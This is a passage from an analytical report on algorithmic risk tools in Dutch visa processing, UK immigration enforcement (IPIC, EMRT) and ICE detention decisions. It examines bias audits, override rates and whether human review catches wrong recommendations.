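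The ministry also argues that the track determines only how much work an application needs. It says that an official always decides on the whole file and that the track can never be a ground for refusal. It adds that closer attention may help applicants, because an officer might interview someone whose file is incomplete instead of refusing at once. This is a fair point, and two thirds of intensive-track applicants did get a visa. The track is much less decisive than the German credit scores in the SCHUFA case, where a low score almost always led to refusal. But intensive-track applicants still wait longer because of what other people from their country did.

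### Two audits of the profiles

The ministry later commissioned two outside studies of bias, which the minister described to parliament in *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2024). She rejected the first, by a government IT group, because it had examined the link between profiles and officers' decisions instead of the algorithm alone, and treated the intensive track as advice to refuse. She also objected to its comparison with Britain, because the Dutch profiles never use nationality as the only factor.

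The ministry accepted the second study, by the Canadian company SigmaRed. The study found no disproportionate discrimination by age, sex or marital status, and found it by nationality only against Yemenis, who made up 0.12% of applicants. The ministry explained that 2% of Yemenis had claimed asylum after receiving a short-stay visa, compared with 0.17% of other nationalities.

SigmaRed's method makes this result less reassuring. SigmaRed first compared how often different nationalities had risk profiles, and the average ratio was about 4, where 1 would mean equal treatment. Adjusting for each nationality's refusal rate brought the average close to 1, but this adjustment assumes that the refusals were fair. If officers had wrongly refused many people from one country, the high refusal rate would make that country's risk profiles look justified.

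SigmaRed itself warned of a feedback loop if the track influences officers, because refusal rates help define the profiles. In the earlier example, country B's refusal rate would be below the Dutch threshold of 16% in the first year and above it once officers checked everyone closely.

The minister replied that refusals in the intensive track had fallen from almost 56% in 2017 to about 33%. That is good evidence against a spiral of ever more refusals, but it does not show that groups can leave the track. The rate could also have fallen because the system began sending stronger applications there.

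### Six invented applicants

The Dutch foreign ministry has tested directly whether the label changes decisions, which the Home Office is not known to have done. In *Bias experiment* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2024), 42 officers each judged six invented applicants, and different officers saw the same applicant with different labels. The ministry left one applicant out of the analysis because every officer had approved that case.

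| Label | Answers | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70 | 60% |
| Regular | 69 | 68% |
| Intensive | 67 | 61% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the ministry concluded that the label does not influence decisions. A similar test in 2019 had given the same result.

The method was sound, but the experiment was too small to support such a firm conclusion. With about 70 answers for each label, the margin of error for the difference between fast and intensive is roughly 16 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with the intensive label leading officers to refuse 15 more applicants in every 100.

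The task also differed from real work. Officers read a few lines about each person and were told that a first impression was enough. They did not search for further evidence, so the test could not show whether a label affects what they look for or how they interpret what they find.

SigmaRed found that profiles and decisions were correlated but could not establish the cause, partly because it lacked data such as applicants' funds. It recommended an experiment that would assign a high-risk profile to applications that officers would normally approve. The minister told parliament that the ministry had already done this, referring to its test with invented applicants, completed three weeks before SigmaRed's report.

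The ministry did agree to monitor the system continuously for possible misclassifications. It was still using the system in February 2026, when the Algorithm Register's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs* page listed it under a new name, "Information Supported Processing".

### How often officers departed from the rating

The Home Office could count how often visa officers went against the risk rating, at least when inspectors asked. In Croydon, officers went against 3.6% of green ratings and 48.6% of red ones. Those figures cover only two months and cannot be compared directly with Istanbul's, which the Home Office supplied in a different format.

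The Dutch ministry compares final decisions with the software's advice to check that officers do not follow it blindly, according to Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision*. But the ministry also insists that an application's track does not indicate whether to grant the visa. On that view, an officer departs from the advice by checking an intensive-track application quickly or a fast-track one closely, not by approving an intensive-track applicant. In answers to parliament, the minister did not say how often officers depart from the advice in this way.

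The minister also argued that officers cannot be following the tracks blindly, because their decisions do not match them one for one. This shows that officers do not always follow the tracks, but the tracks could still influence their decisions. If officers refuse 33% of intensive-track applicants and would have refused only 25% without the label, they will still approve most applications, but the label will have led to eight more refusals for every 100 applicants on that track.

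## Britain's enforcement tool that recommends the next case

The Home Office stopped using colour ratings for visa applicants in 2020, but it uses another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), on people already in Britain who may have to leave. IPIC searches the department's records for people who meet set conditions and recommends an enforcement action for each. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

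IPIC has been in use since 2019–20 and covers both adults and children, according to Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* (2024), which put the number of asylum seekers facing removal action at about 41,000. Most of what outsiders know about the tool comes from heavily redacted training manuals that the Home Office released in October 2024. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, obtained them after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as it recounts in *Automating the hostile environment*.

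### From business rule to recommendation

IPIC applies "business rules", each of which includes or excludes people on stated conditions and recommends a next action. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) reproduces the description of the process that the Home Office gave the regulator. Each rule searches the widest possible pool of records, managers narrow the results, and the software lists them in order of priority.

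The Home Office keeps the conditions secret, so this example is invented. A rule might recommend that staff start preparing the return of anyone who has no permission to stay, no pending application or appeal, and a valid passport on file. If a man's student visa ran out in March, his record shows nothing since, and he has a valid passport on file, IPIC would recommend starting to prepare his return.

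IPIC's recommendations inform actions including detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other government departments, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The group says the tool may process data such as nationality, age, health, vulnerabilities, criminal convictions and past detention. IPIC also uses "associations data", which link a person to others who have had contact with the criminal justice system. Privacy International warns that these links could disadvantage ethnic groups overrepresented in police records.

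Managers decide which recommendations reach which staff. The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) lists filters including age, nationality, region and the date a person is next due to report to the authorities. A manager can assign the results to a work group once, or let IPIC keep adding people who start to meet the criteria and removing those who no longer do. Caseworkers call up their next recommendation with a "Get Next" function.

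Managers can set the nationality filter to include only certain countries or to exclude them. A manager organising a return flight to one country could use it to find people to put on the flight, but Privacy International argues that the filter may amount to direct discrimination. Reviewing each recommendation carefully would not solve this problem. Suppose 1,000 people meet a rule, 200 from each of five countries, and a manager includes only one country. Caseworkers might correctly accept 180 of those 200 recommendations, but the other 800 people would not be considered for enforcement because of their nationality.

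### What it takes to accept or reject

A caseworker who opens a recommendation sees the proposed action and several tabs of information about the person. Before deciding, the caseworker must also check Atlas (the Home Office's case management system) and any other relevant system. The caseworker then has three options.

| | Accept | Reject | Put on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason chosen from a list | No | Yes, one or more | Yes |
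| Written explanation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Last step | Confirm that any updates are in the case system | Confirm | Confirm |
| How long the decision stays open to change in IPIC | 5 days | 20 days | Until someone accepts or rejects |

Suppose the former student claimed asylum yesterday and Atlas shows the claim. To reject the recommendation, the caseworker ticks a reason, writes a note about the claim and, where necessary, updates other records so that IPIC does not recommend the man again. Accepting takes a click and a confirmation, but the caseworker then has to enter any resulting action in the case system, so accepting is not always quicker overall.

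The Home Office wants the written explanations so that it can find faults in its rules and data. If 50 caseworkers reject the tool's recommendations because a rule overlooks one type of application, the department can correct the rule. But it learns about a fault this way only if caseworkers notice it.

Explaining a rejection probably takes much less time than reading the case. If a careful check takes ten minutes and an explanation two, a caseworker who reviews 30 recommendations and rejects six spends 300 minutes checking and 12 explaining. Someone who checked just as carefully but accepted everything would save only the 12 minutes, while someone who accepted everything without opening Atlas would save all 312. Rejecting without reading is harder, because the caseworker must give a reason, and an honest one has to come from the file. Accepting is therefore the easiest way to clear a backlog.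 Privacy International asks what would stop officials under pressure from rubber-stamping recommendations because it is easier.

The group also objects that officials can change a rejection for longer than an acceptance. If a caseworker overlooked the asylum claim and accepted the recommendation, the man's lawyer might not write in until ten days later. By then the acceptance could no longer be changed in IPIC, and an official would have to correct the mistake in the case system. A mistaken rejection could still be changed in IPIC for another ten days. The difference may be a harmless administrative detail, because the action itself happens outside IPIC, but it makes a rejection easier to reconsider than an acceptance.

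#### What an auditor could see

IPIC's reports keep every decision after it disappears from the caseworker's screen. Managers and caseworkers can download a spreadsheet showing who made each decision and when, whether it later changed, and which work group had the case. An auditor could use the spreadsheet to find someone who accepted 100 recommendations in an hour.

The spreadsheet also includes the reasons for rejecting a recommendation or putting it on hold, but none of its unredacted columns gives the reasons for accepting one. A careful acceptance therefore looks the same as a careless one in IPIC. Managers of visa officers in Croydon could similarly overlook careless agreement with the colour rating, because they concentrated on decisions that departed from it.

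The instruction to check Atlas protects against some errors but not others. Checking it may turn up a lawyer's letter that the business rule ignores. But if a clerk has recorded the man's asylum claim on someone else's file, IPIC and Atlas could both show nothing pending, and comparing them would seem to confirm the mistake. Privacy International refers to thousands of such errors, in which people were listed with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

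### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC does not make automated decisions, learn from data or profile anyone. It said staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations and have no targets for how many to accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the case system. The department also checks a random sample of data from its business rules once a year.

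Parts of this defence are strong. The extra step in the case system gives an official another chance to notice a mistake, and staff can correct a written rule more easily than a model that learned its own. But staff with no targets for acceptances may still have targets for the number of cases they complete, and targets of that kind hurried the staff who checked Robodebt notices in Australia. The annual sample could reveal a rule that selects the wrong people, but the Home Office has not said whether it also tests if caseworkers notice those errors.

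The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office said it does not use IPIC in deciding visa applications, removal directions (formal instructions for removing someone), immigration bail or bail conditions. Privacy International found references in the training materials to bail conditions, returns and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in Britain if they lived there before Brexit. Both accounts could be accurate if IPIC recommends that an official consider someone's return and the official then decides separately whether to issue removal directions.

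In October 2024 the Home Office went further and described IPIC as only recommending which case a caseworker should prioritise. That understates its role, because IPIC also recommends people for particular actions. The Home Office's own manual tells caseworkers to decide whether IPIC has "appropriately recommended the individual for the given intervention action".

### Why the manuals remain partly secret

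In November 2024 the ICO ruled on whether the Home Office could keep the blacked-out passages secret. Freedom of information law allows a department to withhold material if releasing it would be likely to harm immigration controls, unless the public interest in releasing it is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it.

The person who requested the documents argued that knowing what IPIC recommends would not help anyone evade it, because migrants would also need to know how much weight it gave each factor and be able to control those factors. The Home Office replied that people could use the information to make their cases look like a low priority, or to work out which groups it planned to target next. The ICO sided with the Home Office on every remaining passage.

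The requester's argument is persuasive for a list of recommended actions, which reveals little about the conditions behind them. It is weaker for the filters and priorities, since someone who knew that IPIC prioritised people with a valid passport might hide theirs.

In the same notice, the ICO accepted the Home Office's statement that IPIC makes no automated decisions and does no profiling. The ICO was deciding a dispute about documents, not whether the tool complies with data protection law. It relied on the Home Office's explanations and user guides, and set aside most of the requester's data protection arguments as not directly relevant. The requester had also asked why the Home Office itself considered IPIC to be profiling with a significant effect on people, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that IPIC does no profiling.

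The ICO pointed out that anyone can ask the Home Office for a copy of their data. But Privacy International reports that people IPIC recommends for action receive no information about the tool, so few would know to ask.

### A score that decides how long a tag stays on

A second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), concerns people on immigration bail, whom the Home Office could detain but allows to live in the community under conditions. One possible condition is a GPS ankle tag that records the wearer's location day and night. Every three months, officials review whether the monitoring is still appropriate.

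The EMRT has two functions, according to Privacy International. It can calculate a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear the ankle tag before moving to a device not attached to the body. It can also recommend at each review whether the person should keep the tag or switch. The second device is less intrusive, but users must still submit biometric information several times a day, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Officials used the tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

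As with IPIC, the official accepts or rejects what the software recommends. Privacy International objects that the official has no discretion beyond this. If the only choices are an ankle tag and the other device, an official who thinks someone needs no monitoring may have no way to record that in the tool.

The data can also mislead the official. Privacy International found an unpublished policy that seems to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail, and the EMRT uses these periods to assess compliance. Suppose a woman's tag loses contact three times because of a faulty battery. The tool could count three breaches and recommend that she keep the tag. An official who knew about the battery could reject the recommendation, but the woman may not realise that she needs to explain the fault. Privacy International describes the information the Home Office gave tag wearers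 about the EMRT as uneven and incomplete.

The harm score raises a more serious legal problem than the recommendation does. If a score automatically means at least six months on a tag, an official who reviews the woman's case after three months may conclude that she is harmless and still be unable to remove the tag. Privacy International argues that the score is itself a solely automated decision. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly about credit scores in the SCHUFA case, although that judgment does not bind British courts. Under Britain's test, the answer would depend on whether an official examines the score, and can change it, before it takes effect.

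The Home Office did not carry out a separate data protection impact assessment for the EMRT. According to Privacy International, it relied on the one for IPIC because the two tools work in similar ways. Relying on it is hard to defend because the Home Office told the ICO that it does not use IPIC to decide bail conditions, and an ankle tag is a bail condition.

The ICO (2024) had already found in March 2024 that the Home Office's pilot scheme for GPS tags broke data protection law. The department had not properly assessed how intrusive constant tracking is or how it might affect people made vulnerable by their immigration status, journey to Britain or limited English. The finding concerned the tags, not the EMRT software, but a proper assessment of the software would have to address the same harms.

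### The complaint of August 2025

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools, asking it to order the Home Office to stop using them to process personal data, or at least to make them comply with the law. Besides objecting to secrecy and discrimination, it argues that the tools' legal basis is too vague, and that the Home Office reuses data collected for other purposes and keeps some data too long. It also argues that human review is so limited that some decisions may be solely automated. The complaint predates Britain's new definition of such decisions, but the old law raised much the same question about nominal human review.

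The Public Law Project, a legal charity, and two law firms, Duncan Lewis and Wilson Solicitors, supplied evidence. Privacy International concludes that officials seem to accept recommendations with little scrutiny and that the design encourages this. The manuals support the claim about design better than the claim about scrutiny. A lawyer can fairly criticise a client's file that records an acceptance without reasons, but the official may still have read the case, because IPIC does not require reasons for accepting a recommendation. Lawyers also mostly meet people whose cases have gone wrong, so their evidence cannot show how common careless acceptances are.

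The ICO's response has been limited so far. Computer Weekly reported that the regulator was investigating, but quoted no statement from it. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, records no outcome.

The manual, the ICO's notice and Privacy International's account of the complaint don't give an acceptance rate for either tool. IPIC's design gives caseworkers an incentive to accept its recommendations, but these sources don't show how often they accept a wrong one.

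The Home Office could easily calculate IPIC's acceptance rate, because the tool's reports page already shows how many recommendations staff accepted, rejected or put on hold under each rule. Publishing one overall figure would not reveal any rule's conditions. But an acceptance rate, like an override rate, does not show how well caseworkers check. A more useful test would be to give a second official a random sample of accepted recommendations without revealing that a colleague had accepted them. If that official rejected 30 out of 500, the Home Office would have reason to look into about 6% of its acceptances, including cases where both officials had read the same file and disagreed.

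## The US detention tool that stopped recommending release

Outsiders know far more about an older American tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, than about IPIC. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, uses it to recommend whether to detain someone during deportation proceedings. ICE tested the tool in Baltimore and Washington in 2012 and had introduced it nationwide by the end of January 2013. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) published the tool's scoring rules after a four-year effort that included a lawsuit. They estimate that the tool guides between 350,000 and 450,000 decisions a year.

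### From interview to recommendation

An ICE officer first checks for vulnerabilities such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole responsibility for a child. The tool then uses ICE's records to determine whether the law makes detention mandatory, as it does after certain crimes and for many people with earlier removal orders. It recommends detention for most people subject to mandatory detention, whatever their risk.

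The tool also scores danger to the public and risk of flight. The danger score comes mainly from criminal records, with more points for serious and recent offences. The flight score depends largely on the interview. It rises if someone has absconded or broken bond before, and falls if they have family, a settled home or a lawyer.

Suppose police in 2013 charged a man with no other record with driving without a licence. The charge gave him a danger score of 2, which counted as low. He lived with his family (−1), had an American wife (−2), had been at the same address for years (−1) and held valid identification (−1). His flight score of −5 just qualified as low, so the tool recommended release. Without the identification he would have scored −4, a medium risk, and the tool would have left the decision to a supervisor.

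ICE changed the recommendations twice in the next two years. The table covers people whom the law did not require ICE to detain. Bond is a payment that secures release.

| Danger | Flight risk | 2012–13 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Offer bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
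| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
| Medium | High | Offer bond | Offer bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Offer bond | Offer bond | Detain |
| High | Medium or high | Offer bond | Detain | Detain |

The officer states whether they agree with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The supervisor sees the two risk levels and can open the facts behind them but does not have to. As with rejections in IPIC, only disagreement requires a written explanation.

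### How ICE fitted the scores to its officers

Accounts of the tool, such as Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, often report that officers overrode about 22% of its recommendations at first and 7.6% after ICE changed the scoring. Both figures come from *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*, a 2015 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The 22% figure covers 228,095 cases from 30 July 2012 to the end of 2013.

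| Tool's recommendation | Final decision: detain without bond | Final decision: offer bond | Final decision: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 |
| Offer bond | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 |
| Release | 252 | 267 | 1,039 |
| Supervisor decides | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 |

Officials departed from the tool's recommendation in 49,861 cases, or 21.9% of the total. But the total includes 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation and left the decision to a supervisor. Without them, the override rate is 26.8%.

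ICE officials overrode the tool mostly because they wanted to detain more people. About 86% of the overrides replaced an offer of bond with detention without bond, and only 13% made the outcome more lenient.

ICE responded by changing the tool in January 2014. According to Evans and Koulish, it wanted to reduce overrides by recommending detention for more people with criminal records, and release for more people with community ties and no record. It lowered the threshold for high danger from 12 points to nine, and raised a recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana from low to medium danger. It also took three points off the flight score for living with family, instead of one, which favored release.

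ICE told the auditors that these changes and some from August 2013 had cut the override rate to 7.6% between January and August 2014. The auditors objected that ICE was measuring whether the tool matched decisions that officers would have made anyway. ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended release, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people whom ICE had refused to release.

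ICE replied that it had designed the tool to make decisions consistent with each other and with its policies, not to predict what judges would do, and that some overrides were desirable. Matching the tool to officers' habits may well have made its recommendations more predictable, but it could not show whether the people ICE detained needed to be in detention.

The new scores may not explain the whole fall. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. In the year after the November 2012 election, the rate of disagreement fell from 30% to just over 15% while ICE was using a single version. As the 2016 election approached, the rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%.

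Koulish and Calvo attribute part of this movement to politics, since the ICE officers' union opposed President Obama's policies and endorsed Donald Trump in 2016. The effect of politics is hard to isolate because officers' caseloads were also changing, and the researchers found that caseloads affected disagreement too. Their finding that officials objected more to low risk ratings than to high ones is firmer. According to the later published version of *The Human Factor*, larger gaps of this kind led to more punitive scoring.

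In February 2015 ICE revised the scores again to match Obama's new enforcement priorities. Entering the country without permission in 2014 or later now added 14 points to the flight score. Nine points were enough for a high rating, and community ties could subtract at most six. Recent arrivals may have weaker ties, but the new score also ignored whether someone had absconded before, which makes little sense in a measure of flight risk. The tool stopped recommending bond at the same time.

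### The change of 5 June 2017

On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release, only detention or referral to a supervisor. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) quotes ICE as saying it made the change to align its processes with President Trump's executive order on border security.

Simple comparisons between years cannot isolate the effect of this change. Evans and Koulish cite a Reuters report that detention of people with no criminal history tripled. But ICE was also arresting more low-risk people under Trump, so detention would have risen even if officers had judged each case as before.

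Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used a better method, regression discontinuity in time. It estimates the trends in releases before and after a date, then measures any jump between them. People ICE arrested just before 5 June should closely resemble those it arrested just after, so a jump on that date probably comes from something that changed that day.

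Hausman found that the share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. ICE had also made the tool refer two thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and the tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, even though the tool now recommended detention for many people it would previously have treated differently.

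An invented example shows how releases can halve even when officers become slightly more willing to disagree with the tool. Its figures roughly follow those of Hausman and the Inspector General.

| Tool's output | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 50 | 20 (40%) | 0 | – |
| Supervisor decides | 240 | 72 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Detain | 710 | 7 (1%) | 920 | 28 (3%) |
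| Total | 1,000 | 99 (9.9%) | 1,000 | 52 (5.2%) |

In this example, releases fall by almost half even though the override rate for detention triples. The loss of 160 referrals matters more here than the loss of the release recommendation, because few people had ever received that recommendation.

ICE supervisors can overrule officers' decisions. Hausman found that after the tool stopped recommending release, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who departed from it and ordered someone's release.

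Hausman had no demographic data, so he could not examine whether the change affected some nationalities or races more than others. He also could not separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of changing the flight scores. Officers may also have taken the new software as a sign of what their superiors wanted. If so, a memo might have had a similar effect, though outsiders would have noticed it more easily. Hausman describes the episode as a policy change that ICE made through its software, and argues that agencies should make such changes openly.

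### Why officers were not simply deferring to the tool

ICE officers deferred to the tool selectively, overriding its release recommendations far more often than its detention recommendations. Hausman found that before June 2017 they overrode well over half of its release recommendations but virtually none of its detention recommendations. In the Inspector General's earlier figures, officials overrode a third of release recommendations and 2% of recommendations to detain without bond.

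The law explains part of this difference. Most people for whom the tool's first version recommended detention without bond were in groups that the law required ICE to detain, so an officer who agreed was usually following the law. But that requirement cannot explain why officials overrode so many release recommendations, or why they turned 42,957 offers of bond into detention without bond.

Officers' own preferences do not explain everything either. If officers had ignored the tool, changing its output would not have cut releases by half. The most likely explanation is that a release recommendation, or a referral, made it easier to release someone. An officer who released a person with the tool's support did not have to justify the decision. After the change, officers had to justify a release in writing, persuade a supervisor and take the blame if the person disappeared or committed a crime.

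Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence matters. They answer to supervisors, unlike judges in criminal bail cases, who have overridden detention recommendations far more often. Automation bias may have played a part, but the officers readily rejected release recommendations, which shows that they could disagree with the tool when they wanted to.

### New York and *Velesaca v. Decker*

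A table in *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) uses records from ICE's New York City office to show how officials treated people with the tool's lowest ratings, meaning low for both danger and flight risk. Hausman, who had worked as a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote the declaration for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit.

| Year | Tool: release | Tool: supervisor decides | Tool: detain | ICE released | ICE detained without bond |
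|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 234 | 1 | 96 | 179 | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 79 | 1 | 44 | 29 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 82 | 0 | 31 | 47 | 66 (58%) |
| 2017 | 148 | 72 | 24 | 33 | 208 (85%) |
| 2018 | 0 | 144 | 19 | 5 | 158 (97%) |

In 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 of these people, all by 5 June. ICE released only 33 in the whole year, so officials rejected at least 115 of the recommendations, or 78%. In 2016 they rejected at least 43%. New York's officials were therefore already rejecting most release recommendations before the software changed. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, date the shift to February 2017 and argue that the June change made it formal.

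In the 2018 figures, the tool made no recommendation in 144 of the 163 low-risk cases and left the decision to an ICE supervisor. Supervisors chose detention without bond in at least 139 of those cases. The common claim that the tool by then recommended detention for everyone is therefore wrong.

In his declaration, Hausman attributes the fall in New York's releases to the changes in the tool's recommendations. His figures for all risk levels only partly support this explanation for the June 2017 change. The share of people the office released without bond fell from 26% in 2014 to 6% in 2015, so most of the fall came two years earlier, around the time ICE stopped recommending bond and adopted its new priorities. His 2025 study avoids this problem because it looks for a sudden change on one date.

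The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had requested the records in July 2018 and used them in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit filed in February 2020. The plaintiffs argued that ICE's New York office had an unlawful policy of refusing release. Where detention is not mandatory, American law lets ICE detain someone, offer bond of at least $1,500 or release them on conditions. Regulations require it to consider each person's danger and flight risk. Between June 2017 and September 2019, the office's tool rated 322 people low on both, and the office detained 310 of them without bond.

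ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke defended the tool to Vice in 2018 by saying that deportation officers always make the final decision on custody. He also said that the tool could still make recommendations on bond, but the New York records contain no such recommendations after 13 February 2015.

In 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction against the no-release policy, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win. The ruling was provisional and applied to one office. Because the plaintiffs were challenging a policy, they could rely on the pattern across hundreds of cases and did not have to prove that software had caused any particular detention. Canadian visa applicants have struggled to provide that kind of proof.

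An individual detainee could not have seen that pattern. Someone in discretionary detention can ask an immigration judge for release, but the hearing may take weeks to arrange. Evans and Koulish report that ICE keeps the tool's result from the judge, the detainee and the detainee's lawyer, so a person whom ICE had rated low-risk and detained anyway would not know to mention the rating.

### An audit of releases, but not of detentions

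The Inspector General returned to the tool in June 2024. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them (about 3.5%). The auditors sampled 266 of those releases and found that officials had not adequately justified 190 (71%). If the sample was representative, about 8,400 of the releases lacked adequate justification.

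A poorly explained release may still have been right. ICE processed about 273,000 people in the 2023 fiscal year and had money for an average of 25,000 beds a day, so officers had to release some people for lack of space. The tool had rated 328 of those released as a high danger to the public and 11,608 as a high flight risk. If ICE was still using the 2015 scoring, many of those rated a high flight risk may have received that rating just because they had entered the country recently.

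The auditors examined only the cases where officials rejected a recommendation to detain. The other 327,724 people stayed in detention as the tool had recommended, and nobody checked whether officials had good reasons for agreeing. Croydon's visa managers also concentrated on decisions that departed from the colour rating. At ICE, this means an unexplained release counts against an officer but an unexplained detention goes unnoticed.

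ICE failed to use the tool to assess 43% of detainees in 2022 and 33% in 2023. The New York and Newark offices completed all of their assessments, but Denver completed only 24.7%, and officers in Houston told the auditors that each office could "do things their way". The unit that had supervised the process disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not reassigned its responsibilities.

ICE accepted both of the Inspector General's recommendations. One was for a formal policy on when officers must use the tool and how they must justify departures. The other was to put an office in charge. The federal oversight website's entry for *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used* lists the first as closed and the second as open.

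### Whether the tool still matters

A risk score can affect a decision only if officials have a choice. In July 2025 ICE began treating people who had entered the country without inspection as subject to mandatory detention, even if they had lived there for years, and the Board of Immigration Appeals adopted the same reading of the law that September. Federal judges have disagreed about whether that reading is correct. Where ICE applies it, the man with the American wife would stay in detention if he had crossed the border without inspection, however low his scores. No supervisor could release him for being harmless.

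The tool can still influence decisions about people who overstayed a visa, unless a criminal record or an earlier removal order makes their detention mandatory. It also matters wherever a court rejects the government's reading, because ICE must then once again decide whom to release. The Inspector General's figures end in September 2023, so they don't show how often officers have overridden the tool under the new policy.

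### Whether human review makes a tool low-impact

Federal guidance from April 2025 requires agencies to take extra precautions, such as testing and impact assessments, with "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, has kept some tools out of this category on the ground that an official makes the decision, the argument Froude calls a fallacy.

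The department has a reasonable point about tools that contribute one fact among many. If an officer uses software to find an address and then investigates independently, the software is hardly the principal basis for an arrest. But an official's involvement doesn't show how much the software influenced the decision. In Hausman's study, officials made every final decision both before and after June 2017, yet releases fell by half when ICE changed the tool.

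The Risk Classification Assessment might also fall outside the high-impact category because it may not count as AI. The federal definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and the tool adds up points that ICE staff assigned. If it isn't AI under that definition, the guidance on high-impact AI does not apply to it, however strongly it influences who stays in detention.

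## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

ICE's records show how often officials overrode its detention tool, but not how often they were right to do so. To measure that, researchers need an independent way to tell which recommendations were wrong. They can plant errors in an experiment, study a tool that malfunctioned, or compare decisions with how people later behaved. Most of this research is on child welfare, criminal courts and hiring, not immigration.

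### Green's case against relying on review

In his 2022 survey of policies, Green based his doubts about human review on earlier research. In one study, London police judged matches from live facial recognition to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Green also argued that a promise of human review can legitimise a flawed tool. An agency can praise the tool as more accurate than its staff, then answer complaints about mistakes by pointing out that staff check it. Austria's employment service described its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion". Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green found this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

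Green wanted agencies to publish evidence that their form of review works, and to get public approval, before adopting a tool. The EDPS has since come close to his view, warning that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* supports his point about legitimacy, noting that people may trust AI more if they believe human oversight can prevent problems. But that trust is misplaced only if the oversight fails, and the evidence on whether it does is more mixed than Green's survey suggests.

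### A fault in a child-welfare score

The best evidence that officials can catch a tool's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones to report possible child abuse or neglect, call workers decide whether to investigate. From August 2016, a tool also showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault set some of the tool's input data to zero, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. Researchers could later calculate the correct one.

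De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. If they had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct. Their suspicions were often justified, since social workers who investigated opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

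Call workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated such cases noticeably less often only in the highest score range, where the tool marked some cases for mandatory investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake, though some investigations in the second group may have been justified on other grounds.

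The study's most encouraging result is about scores that were too low, but a wrong risk flag on a visa application resembles a score that is too high. In the study, a score is also wrong only if it differs from what the tool should have calculated, so the results do not show whether call workers would notice a correctly calculated score that misjudged a family.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

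*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

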